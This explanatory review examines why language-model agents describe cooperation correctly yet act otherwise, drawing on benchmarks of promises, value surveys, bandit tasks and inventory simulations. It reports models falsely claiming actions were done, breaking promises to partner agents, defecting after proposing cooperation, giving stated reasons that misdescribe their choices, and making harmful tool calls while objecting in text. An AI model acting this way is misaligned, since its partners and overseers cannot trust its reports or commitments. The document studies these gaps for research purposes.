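# Why Language Model Agents Describe Cooperation Correctly yet Fail to Carry It Out

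## Saying and doing in cooperation: the terms and the basic measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, where it reads a situation, writes text and takes actions that change something outside the text, such as a file, a calendar or the state of a game. Developers increasingly give several agents a shared task, so the agents have to cooperate. Agents tend to talk about cooperation well. They can explain why teammates should share information, predict a partner's next move, agree on a division of labour and promise to keep to it, but researchers have repeatedly seen them act differently afterwards.

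A say–do gap is any mismatch between what an agent states and what it then does. A knowing–doing gap is a narrower case in which the agent states or computes the right answer and still picks another action. Verbal competence is the ability to state correctly what cooperation requires in a given situation, and enacted behaviour means the actions the agent takes in the task. Words such as "promise" and "know" describe outputs here. An agent has promised something when it has written a sentence that a partner would read as a promise, whatever happened inside the model.

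### Two outputs from one model

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), splits an agent into the model and the harness, which is ordinary code. The harness builds the prompt, reads the model's output, calls tools and feeds the results into the next prompt. Scaffold is a broader term for all the prompts, tools, memory and rules around the model. The model produces only text. Some of that text is a message to a person or a partner, and some is formatted as a tool call, which the harness turns into an operation on a file or a move in a game. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the answer or action and that partners usually don't see.

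In this arrangement, the message and the tool call can disagree. If the model writes "I have saved the file", that sentence goes into a message log, but the file changes only if the model also writes a save command and the harness runs it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this separation in its tests of coding agents, which have one tool for sending messages and others for files and the terminal, and can use any of them at any time.

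An agent's text and tool calls can contradict each other even within one short session. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, and scored the text and the tool calls separately. Among the cases with a substantive tool call, 8.57% paired a harmful call with a refusal or an ethical objection in the text. The exact figure is uncertain because another model labelled the cases, and its precision for this category was only two thirds in a check against 83 human labels. The requests did not involve cooperation, but the results show that someone reading only the messages would have missed the harm.

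### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

Suppose two agents, A and B, work on the same settings file. A has to add a currency option and B a logging option. Their developer gives each agent 3 points if both options work in the merged file and 0 points otherwise. The merge works if one agent edits the top half and the other edits the bottom half, regardless of who takes which. This is a common-interest task, in which no agent gains from another's failure. The agents only have to coordinate, meaning fit their actions together.

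Suppose the developer now scores each agent separately. The agents have agreed on which parts each will edit, but each can still choose whether to spend time checking its edit against its partner's work.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 3 each | A 1, B 4 |
| A skips | A 4, B 1 | 2 each |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by skipping, and the same holds for B. Yet two agents that skip end up with less than two that check. This is a social dilemma: each agent gains by not cooperating although all lose if none cooperates. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes it as a tension between individual and collective rationality. To cooperate, in this setting, is to pass up a private gain for the joint benefit. (Usage varies. In their glossary, Khatua and colleagues reserve "cooperation" for work towards a shared goal in which an agent may also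 help beyond its own responsibilities.)

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines agents as having a common interest only if any increase in one agent's payoff comes with an increase for the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that their preferences must be identical, not merely symmetric. If A and B each want their own version of a disputed line to survive the merge, their preferences are symmetric but conflict.

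Some cases fall in between. If the lone skipper's score drops from 4 to 2, the temptation disappears, but an agent that expects its partner to skip still does better by skipping too (2 points instead of 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) states that cooperation can bring the best result in such a game, but only if agents expect it of each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) points out that many real coordination problems are not dilemmas at all, because the helper gives up almost nothing by sharing documentation or unblocking a teammate.

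Agents can fail at pure coordination without ill will or lack of skill. *Multi-Agent Risks* reports a driving simulation with two GPT-3.5 models. One was fine-tuned on American rules, under which drivers yield to an emergency vehicle by moving right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Without the fine-tuning, the same models failed in 2 of 40.

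Temptation can explain a broken promise in the dilemma but not in the common-interest version, where A gains nothing by promising to edit the bottom half and then editing the top. *Multi-Agent Risks* predicts that miscoordination will fade as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others, whereas failures that come from conflicting objectives may get worse as agents become more capable.

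### Four kinds of statement

An agent can state a general principle, a prediction about its partner, a plan or a promise. A different act bears out each.

| Statement | In the shared file | Act that would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "Teammates should not overwrite each other's work." | Leaving B's lines alone whenever overwriting is possible |
| Prediction | "B will edit the top half." | Editing the bottom half |
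| Plan | "Read the file, edit the bottom half, run the tests." | Taking those steps in that order |
| Promise | "I will edit only the bottom half." | Editing the bottom half and nothing else |

A principle is the easiest to get right, since the agent can state it before seeing any situation. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a concrete case with several options, then pushed back against its choice. The concrete case tests the principle, and an agent can hold the principle without recognising that the case falls under it.

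Predictions are a special case because the action that matches a prediction is usually different from the action predicted. Following earlier work, van Duijn and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do or think, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to that prediction. An agent that correctly expects B to work in the top half, then edits the top half itself, has literal theory of mind but lacks functional theory of mind, at least on that occasion.

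A plan can stay private, but an announcement tells others which action an agent intends to take. A commitment is an announcement or promise that partners are meant to rely on. Most commitments between LLM agents are cheap talk, meaning communication that binds no one and has no direct effect on payoffs. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition from earlier agent theory, in which a debtor owes a creditor an action, once some condition holds and within some period, unless something releases the debtor. That definition excludes sentences that only resemble promises, such as "I can set reminders". It also makes clear how a broken promise harms a partner, who has already planned around the owed action. Khatua and colleagues saw this with coding agents that broke explicit promises to each other.

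### Five candidate causes

The same visible failure, A promising the bottom half and then editing the top, could come about in at least five ways.

1. *The agent cannot execute.* It lacks the tool, the permission or the skill. Tang and colleagues studied the plainest case, a chatbot that offers to remind the user tomorrow although it will not run again until the user writes. With no tools and no description of their situation, four small open-weight models made such empty promises, or falsely reported the action as done, in 45.9% of responses. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%. Whether failed execution can hide an intact competence is a debate of its own.
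2. *The agent has lost track of the state.* It means to keep its word, but its picture of the file or the rules is wrong. In one game in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, when Option A was defection.
3. *The agent misjudges its partner.* A expects B to ignore the agreement and acts to protect itself, as in the stag hunt.
4. *The agent pursues another objective.* It may want the extra point in the dilemma, or it may put finishing its own feature above a working merge.
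5. *The statement never guided the action.* The agent writes the cooperative sentence because such sentences fit the conversation, and picks the action on other grounds.

A single episode rarely shows which of these explanations is correct. In another game from *From Apology to Action*, Claude proposed that both players choose the cooperative option, then defected while its opponent cooperated. Claude could have had a different objective, the proposal could have had no bearing on its choice, or it could have mixed up the options again.

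Researchers can better identify why an agent fails to cooperate by changing one thing at a time. If the agent cannot execute the action, a new tool or skill should help. If it has lost track of the state, a fresh copy of the file should fix the problem. Reliable information about the partner should correct a misjudgement, and new payoffs should change the behavior of an agent that is pursuing a different goal. Tang and colleagues ran one such test by telling small models when they run and what they can remember. This cut failures nearly in half where no tool existed, so a good part of those failures came from missing information about the models' own situation. The same information had no effect where a scheduling tool was available.

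It is hardest to establish that a statement never guided an agent's actions. Researchers can show that a model contains the right information by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's internal activations. But van Duijn and colleagues warn that the model may not use the information a probe finds.

### Counting statements against actions

The basic measure is a two-by-two table of statements and actions, each marked right or wrong. For each episode, a researcher marks an agent's statement right if it names what cooperation required, and its action right if it does what cooperation required. The researcher should judge the action itself, not the result. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that a team can succeed through one member's solo effort, or fail even though its members partly cooperated. If agent A edits the agreed half and agent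 B overwrites it, A's action is still right.

Suppose that in 100 episodes, the statement is right in 90 and the action is right in 60. If both are right in *x* episodes (the overlap), then only the statement is right in 90 − *x*, only the action is right in 60 − *x*, and neither is right in *x* − 50.

| | Right action | Wrong action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statement | *x* | 90 − *x* | 90 |
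| Wrong statement | 60 − *x* | *x* − 50 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so the totals allow any value of *x* from 50 to 60, even though an agent at 50 is very different from one at 60.

| Overlap | Right statement, wrong action | Wrong statement, right action | Both wrong | Right actions after right statements | Right actions after wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
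| 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 56% | 100% |
| 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 67% | 0% |

At an overlap of 50, the agent acts correctly after every wrong statement, so it does better after wrong statements than after correct ones. At 54, which is 90% of 60, statement and action are unrelated, so the agent acts correctly 60% of the time whatever it has stated. At 60, the agent never acts correctly after a wrong statement. A paper that reports only "90% of statements and 60% of actions correct" is compatible with all three cases. These averages guarantee a knowing–doing gap in at least 30 episodes, but they cannot show whether the agent's statements guide its actions.

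The last two columns of the table above give the key comparison, which comes from studies of behaviour. *Saying and Doing* (Matthews, Shimoff and Catania, 1987) proposed comparing the probability of doing given saying with the probability of doing given not saying. Correspondence is positive when the first is high and the second is low. *Correspondence Between Definitions and Procedures* (Catania, Shimoff and Matthews, 1987) pointed out that, as a result, an observer can identify correspondence only over many occasions, including some on which the subject does not make the statement. In the table, wrong statements count as not saying.

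LLM agents often provide no such occasions. In 5,760 runs by Kang and colleagues, all three models professed commitment to the rules at ceiling levels, while their decisions under pressure differed from model to model. Because there were hardly any wrong statements, the second row of the table is empty or nearly so, and the say–do gap is essentially the rate of wrong actions. The study is a useful warning against trusting professions of compliance, but it cannot show whether those professions affected the models' decisions.

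The scoring method can also create an apparent gap between what agents say and what they do. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, compared the decisions that poker-playing agents stated with the moves they made. When a program searched the agents' free text for phrases like "should raise", Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to contradict itself in 26.4% of decisions. When the agent had to put its decision on a labelled line, the figure fell to 0.7%. The free text mentioned several possible moves in passing, and the program often picked up the wrong one.

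Even a full and accurate table shows only an association between statement and action. The overlap of 60 could come from 60 easy episodes, in which the agent's statement and action are always right, and 40 hard ones, in which its action always fails and its statement is right 30 times. In the hard episodes, the action fails whether the statement is right or wrong, and the easy episodes contain no wrong statements for comparison. Pooling the two groups produces the strongest association the totals allow, even though the statement may not have affected the action in any episode. To test whether it did, a researcher has to change or remove the statement, keep the rest of the episode the same, and see whether the action changes.

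## Surveys and scenarios that compare stated values with choices

The easiest way to compare what models say with what they do comes from psychology. A researcher asks a model what it values or what it is like, usually on a numbered scale. In a separate conversation, the researcher describes a situation, offers options that express different values, and scores how well the model's choices agree with its ratings. For example, a model might rate "I help my teammates" at 6 out of 7 and later have to choose between checking its edit against a partner's work and moving on to its own next task.

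Few studies of this kind measure cooperativeness itself. Most use one of two general inventories. Schwartz's theory of basic human values has ten categories, including power, security and benevolence (roughly, care for the people around one). The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Benevolence and agreeableness are the closest to cooperativeness.

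### Altruism, trust and agreeableness

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) measured altruism in 24 models. On average, the models rated their own altruism at 5.65 on a scale of 1 to 7, which is 77.5% of the way up the scale. In forced choices between two options, they took the altruistic one 65.6% of the time. The 12-point difference does not by itself show that the models overclaimed, because a rating of 5.65 is not a prediction of altruistic choices 77.5% of the time.

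Comparing the models with each other is safer because only their order matters. Mistral Large gave itself the highest rating, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose altruistically most often (85.4%). Llama 3.1 8B rated itself lowest, while Mistral Nemo chose altruistically least often (47.9%, about chance). A word-association test, on which all 24 models leaned towards altruism, did not predict their choices.

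The trust game avoids the problem of units. One player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to give back. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), Llama and Gemma models play the sender, each in the role of an invented person with a given age, personality and other traits. The model forecasts its own actions over several rounds against a recipient with a known strategy, and the researchers compare the forecast with its play. Both are measured in the same sums of money, so a mismatch is easy to interpret. The researchers also ask the model how a trait such as age should affect the amount sent, then check whether it has that effect across the simulated players.

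*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies cooperativeness through agreeableness. It has 11 short tasks, each tied to one facet of a Big Five trait. Two of them cover trust and compassion, which are facets of agreeableness. In each task the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains it in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores the number and explanation together from 1 to 5, and a calibration step maps the result onto the range of human questionnaire answers. The table gives agreeableness scores for people and for six of the 14 models.

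| | Questionnaire | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.59 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.44 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.08 | 3.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.53 | 3.54 |
| GLM-5 | 4.89 | 3.95 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4.58 | 2.51 |

Eleven of the 14 models described themselves as more agreeable than their task scores indicated. GLM-5's choices scored nearly a full point below its self-description but were still more agreeable than the average person's. Only MiniMax M2.5 both described itself as very agreeable and made choices that scored well below the human average.

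However, these two tasks are weak measures. Yang, Miao and colleagues kept a task only if people's scores on it correlated with their questionnaire answers, and the trust and compassion tasks barely qualified, with correlations of 0.209 and 0.276. A correlation of 0.209 means that self-rated trust accounts for about 4% of the variation in task scores. The scores also depend partly on the written explanation, so some of what is counted as action is more self-description.

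### How the scoring changes the gap

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) is one of the largest studies of this type. It combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, and tested 56 values in each of the 132 resulting settings, for a total of 7,392 pairs of setting and value. The researchers first asked seven models how far they agreed with each value in each setting, then had them choose between two actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. They averaged over eight wordings of each question and reduced every answer to "agree" or "disagree".

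Their main measure is the F1 score, which here works out as

F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *e*)

where *m* is the number of pairs in which the model disagreed both times and *e* is the number of mismatches. Pairs in which the model agreed both times do not enter the formula. The scores ran from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o mini.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's two answers differed in 19.2% of pairs, so its F1 score of 0.179 does not mean that it acted on its stated values 18% of the time. For the other models, the answers differed in 14.3% to 16.3% of pairs. F1 is so low because 70–80% of all answers were "agree", and the formula ignores pairs in which both answers were "agree". The ranking also depends on the measure, since GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches but a lower F1 than GPT-4o mini.

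Simple agreement has the opposite fault of overstating how consistent the models are. Two unrelated sets of answers, each with 75% "agree", would match 62.5% of the time by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). Most of the models scored clearly higher than that but were still some way from consistent.

The direction of the mismatches is more informative than either total. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then picked the action that expresses it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite, endorsing a value and then picking the action against it in 903 of 1,106 mismatches. Such lopsided errors are more likely to come from different answering habits on the two tasks, such as a general tendency to choose the affirmative option, than from hundreds of separate failures to follow stated values that all happened to go in the same direction.

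### Whether people show the same gap

Psychologists have long known about this kind of mismatch. In the early 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and called at 251 places to eat or sleep, one of which turned them away. *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) reports that when he later wrote to the same places, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had met one couple accompanied by a white professor, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who had received them. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) later pooled 88 studies and found a moderate average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour.

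For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice, had two models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and turned these into 15,000 four-option questions. Ten models and 47 people answered the same 40-item values questionnaire and then chose actions, with each person seeing about 110 scenarios. The correlation between their reported values and the values their choices expressed was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

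Both numbers are close to the human average that Kraus found, and the difference between them means little because each correlation compares scores on only ten values. A correlation of 0.41 over ten points has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.8. Human answers are noisy too. When participants saw a scenario again with its options reordered, they repeated their choice 69.4% of the time.

More surprisingly, the choices were very similar. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above, and the models' average correlated with the people's average at 0.99. One post comes from a mother whose former partner wants to introduce their son to a new girlfriend. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to go over their agreement. These options express different values, but they also differ in how sensible they are. If most respondents pick the most sensible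 advice, a values questionnaire will predict their choices poorly even though no one has failed to act on their values.

Yang, Miao and colleagues also have a human baseline. Their overall measure is the mean squared difference between questionnaire and task scores across the five traits. People scored 0.445 and the models ranged from 0.189 to 2.170, with 11 of the 14 above the human figure. A model with no discernible personality will look consistent on this measure. The lowest score came from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model that stayed near the middle of the scale on most traits.

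People and models differ in the direction of the gap between their self-ratings and their task scores. On each trait, the human averages for the questionnaire and the tasks are within 0.2 of each other, so some people must rate themselves above their task scores and others below. The averages are likely to be close because the calibration fits the task scores to human questionnaire answers. All 14 models, however, rated themselves more conscientious than their task scores indicated, and 13 rated themselves less neurotic. A gap between stated values and choices is therefore ordinary in people too, but the models stand out for how consistently flattering their self-descriptions are.

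### When the choice does not follow from the statement

A mismatch counts against a model only if the value it stated requires the choice that the researcher scored as right, which is often not the case. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a model endorsed loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, then chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. The text of that option contrasted such criticism with unwavering support in every instance, which many loyal people would also reject.

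*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which are what someone says they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. The study gave each model 23 general questions, each worded 11 ways, and then 124 concrete scenarios. If a model favours a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) and in 5 of 10 scenarios (50%), its deviation is the difference, 0.32. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

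The reciprocity category, which covers fair treatment and mutual cooperation, is the one relevant to this topic. GPT-4.1 deviated by an average of 0.617 in this category, its worst result in any category, and Gemini by an average of 0.288. Each average covers four general questions, and GPT-4.1's deviations on them ranged from 0.267 to 0.900.

Some of the published examples from other categories are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 said that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then declined to swerve a car into two people to save five. Someone can accept the first choice and still reject the second, which sacrifices two lives instead of one. In another example, the model agreed that pay should reflect contribution. It then had to explain why an employee who contributes 5% less than others insists on an equal bonus. It cited self-interest when the employee was a colleague, and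 the difficulty of measuring performance when the employee was "you". These answers show a double standard about motives, but they don't show how the model would set pay.

Wording can also hide a gap between stated values and choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. If a model states no principle, researchers have nothing to compare its choices with, however erratic those choices are.

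In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' self-reported traits relate to their behaviour as they do in people. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-control, then tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%. Qwen3-235B was the only model that clearly beat chance, at 82%.

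They also told the models to be agreeable. Self-rated agreeableness then rose so reliably that a statistical model could predict from the ratings whether the instruction had been given, but sycophancy hardly changed. This is good evidence that personality questionnaires are poor predictors of a model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that models are inconsistent, because a model could be consistent without showing the same correlations between self-ratings and behavior that humans do. For example, an assistant can rate itself as agreeable and keep to its view of a moral dilemma without contradicting itself.

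### Statements kept apart from the choice

In most of these studies, the model answers the questionnaire in one conversation and faces the scenario in another. Its earlier rating is not in the text it reads when it chooses, so the rating cannot influence the choice. The researchers are therefore testing whether two separate outputs reflect the same underlying tendency, not whether the model sticks to an earlier answer. Gu and colleagues separated the conversations on purpose, because models that can see their earlier answer tend to stay consistent with it.

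Huang and colleagues gave four models a value and asked which of four actions best expressed it. The models were right 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most, with an average drop of 3.9%. The difference between recognising the right action and taking it is real but small here.

Yang, Miao and colleagues found a similar gap with assigned personalities. In 12 of 14 models, the questionnaire answers followed the assigned personality more closely than the choices did. The researchers then had the models state their traits, identify which ones the situation involved, and work out how to act consistently with them before acting. The average gap fell by 21%, and 12 of 13 models improved.

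In a comparison on seven models, the three questions cut the gap by 0.416 on average, and a bare reminder of the personality cut it by 0.330. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning widened it slightly. Most of the benefit apparently came from reminding the model of the trait. This is more consistent with models not applying a trait unless the prompt mentions it than with models pursuing some other goal.

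Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, went further and asked for the statement together with the choice. Their models chose between two options, such as two drugs, that differed on four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In the same answer, the model named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers worked out how much weight each model gave to each attribute by fitting logistic regressions, each based on 4,800 other choices:

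log-odds of choosing A = *b*₀ + Σ *b*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is how many levels better A is on attribute *i*, and *b*ᵢ is that attribute's weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, the drugs tie on everything else, and *b*₀ is zero. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, the sum is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the regression predicts B, mainly because of safety.

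Across four model families, with and without extended reasoning, the regression correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute that the model named matched the one inferred from its behaviour only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches are minor, since two attributes can matter almost equally. The named and inferred attributes differed in 11.0% of cases where the leading attribute was clearest and 42.0% where it was least clear.

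The researchers also took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as its reason differed from the one the regression inferred, and deleted one or the other from the problem. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named one. The regression therefore identified what drove the decision better than the model's stated reason did, even though the model gave that reason in the same line as its choice. An agent could be similarly wrong about why it skipped a check for a teammate.

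### When the act is a tool call

In all of the studies above, the "action" is a letter, a number or a line of text with no further effect. Lumen-bench, the test of harmful workplace requests, is closer to real conduct because the model can call tools. Bonás and colleagues ran 194,400 trials, of which 16,822 included a substantive tool call, defined as one that could change something and had at least one meaningful argument. In 1,441 of those 16,822 trials, a refusal or an objection accompanied a harmful call, which gives their say–do rate of 8.57%.

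The 1,441 cases make up 0.7% of all trials but 9.0% of the trials with a harmful call. Replaying the calls in a simulated company changed its records or systems in 69% of these cases.

The rate varied widely by language and by whether the model was instructed to weigh requests carefully and refuse harmful ones.

| Language | With ethical instructions | Without | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
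| Portuguese | 9.9% | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| English | 7.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| Hindi | 22.4% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| Mandarin | 40.0% | 10.3% | 16.1% |

Ethical instructions cut harmful actions from 13.64% of trials to 2.76%, even though the say–do rate went up. The rate rose because far fewer substantive calls remained, and a larger share of those came with an objection.

Llama 3.1 8B produced 218 of the 268 say–do cases in Mandarin under ethical instructions, and excluding it lowers the Mandarin rate from 40% to about 13%. The rate varied even more between models than between languages, from zero in several models to half of all substantive calls in Llama 4 Scout. The comparison between languages is also less certain than it appears in the table, because Claude translated the requests from Portuguese without systematic human review, and the researchers checked the labels against human judgement only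 in Portuguese.

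## Tests of a single agent acting on its own knowledge and plans

An agent that agrees to edit the bottom half of a file and then edits the top half may have trouble acting on its own conclusions in general, even without a partner. Researchers can measure that trouble by giving one agent a task to do alone. Because the agent has no one to trust, mislead or exploit, any gap between what it works out and what it does must have some other cause.

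### Computing the best choice, then making another

A bandit is a simple decision problem that takes its name from slot machines. The agent faces several buttons, each of which pays random rewards around an average that the agent doesn't know, and it has a fixed number of presses in which to collect as much as it can. Pressing the best button so far earns reward now, while trying another may reveal a better one. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm balances the two by giving each button a value, which in a standard version is

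value = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After ten presses, a button with eight presses and an average of 0.5 has a value of 1.26, and one with two presses and an average of 0.3 has a value of 1.82, so the algorithm presses the second. An untried button comes before both.

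Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma2 27B write out this algorithm, compute the values and then choose a button, 50 times in each of 64 bandits. They counted the model as "knowing" if the button with the highest value in its reasoning was the right one. They called its choice optimal if it pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the highest-valued button among those it had already tried. The model's reasoning was correct in 87% of decisions. In those decisions, its choice was greedy 58% of the time and optimal only 21% of the time.

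By these definitions, a greedy choice can differ from the optimal one only while some button is untried. The model therefore worked out that it should try a new button, then pressed a familiar one. A single untried button can add dozens of failures to the count, because the model repeats the omission at every step until it presses that button. When Schmied and colleagues had the agent try every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B came close to matching the UCB algorithm. It could choose well among buttons it had tried, and its main weakness was failing to explore.

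They also fine-tuned the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote its reasoning, pressed a button and received a reward, and training made reasoning and actions more likely if they earned more reward. This lowered regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy. The 2B model also tried more of the buttons (coverage rose by 12%), though both models still explored less well than they should. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning narrows the knowing–doing gap, based mainly on the two small models' lower regret and wider exploration. However, the 87% and 58% come from the 27B model, which they did not fine-tune.

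These are all small, older-generation models, and the percentages do not hold even for other models of similar size. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a three-button version in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly on 13.7% of steps and acted correctly on 41.6% of those, so most of its errors were in its reasoning, before it chose an action.

Newer models do only partly better on a related test. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models to name the tools a task required without running anything, and separately had them do the same tasks with the tools available. They scored each list of tools by its overlap with the correct list. On tasks that were impossible without tools, GPT-5 scored 96.6 for naming the tools and 81.5 for using them, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.0 and 93.9. Extended reasoning closed the gap for Qwen3-235B, raising its score for use from 57.3 to 97.2,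 but DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, scored 98.6 for naming the tools and 55.9 for using them.

The gap was much larger on tasks that needed no tools. GPT-5.5 correctly answered that no tool was necessary for 68.1% of these tasks but refrained from calling one in only 32.7%. So in at least 35% of these tasks, it called a tool even though it recognised in the other test that it didn't need one.

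### Telling a wrong diagnosis from a wrong response

In a bandit task, the agent sees every past reward. In most real tasks it has to infer part of the situation, so a bad result could come from misreading the situation or from responding badly to a correct reading. Researchers often compare the agent with a reference player, but this doesn't distinguish the two causes if the reference player can see facts hidden from the agent. Suppose an agent running a warehouse spends $9,000, and a reference player that knows how long the port will stay blocked spends $6,000. The extra $3,000 comes partly from not knowing about the port and partly from poor decisions, but the comparison can't show how much comes from each.

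*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) solved most of this problem by giving the reference player the same information as the agent. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as demand, port congestion and a supplier's health, change over time. The agent sees only noisy signs of them, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Each week it must place an order and write down what it believes is happening. Its orders never affect the hidden conditions, so every player on a given instance faces the same shocks.

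The reference player keeps a probability for each possible state of each condition and updates it with Bayes' rule. If it puts the chance of congestion at 20% and then sees a waiting time four times as likely with congestion as without, its estimate rises to 50%. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each and takes the one that is cheapest overall. Deb and Krishnan disclose that the player has an advantage over the LLM, because its calculations use the simulator's true probabilities while the LLM gets only a description in words.

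At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that tops stock up to a fixed level and ignores all the signs. An agent's skill score shows where its costs fall between the two:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference player)

On one instance, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore saved $562 relative to the rule, compared with the reference player's $2,169, which gives a skill score of 562 / 2,169 = 0.26. An agent that scores below zero would have done better to ignore the signs and follow the rule.

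Two other measures use the weekly statements, which another model labelled. Detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the agent's first mention of it. The knowing–doing rate is the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the agent still ran out of stock. Each of four models played 50 instances.

| | Problems detected | Mean lag (weeks) | Skill | Knowing–doing rate | Same, long-lasting problems |
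|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% | 43% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% | 40% |

The models were about equally good at noticing problems, and the two with the worst scores noticed them fastest. The difference in scores must therefore come mostly from how the models responded to the problems they noticed.

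The knowing–doing rate is hard to interpret. All four models ran out of stock more often in problem weeks they had diagnosed than in those they had missed (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), because the worst problems are easiest to notice and hardest to withstand. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. And the rate doesn't count overspending, which seems to be how the two weakest models lost money. DeepSeek-V4-Pro once responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks, flying in goods and ordering 80 units on top of 117 already on the way, when demand was about 20 a week.

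Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another instance. It correctly diagnosed a blocked port, then declined to order more because it had 104 units in transit, although those units were stuck behind the same port. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure of action, but it could equally be a failure to work out what the diagnosis implied. An agent that can identify congestion may still misjudge how long it will last. The results do show that the ability to recognise problems did not distinguish these models, at least in one simulated business with a single run per instance.

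In medicine, much of the difficulty comes before the agent chooses an action, in getting from the evidence to a diagnosis. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) tested agents that follow patients over time and found them much better at recognising clinical evidence than at judging the patient's state or choosing the next step. Models' ranks on recognising evidence correlated only weakly with their ranks on choosing actions (0.37).

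### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Agents also fail because tasks are long. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *N* steps without error with probability *p*ᴺ. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is then

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% chance of success, *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that this is only a baseline, since an agent may recover from an error, and one error may make others more or less likely.

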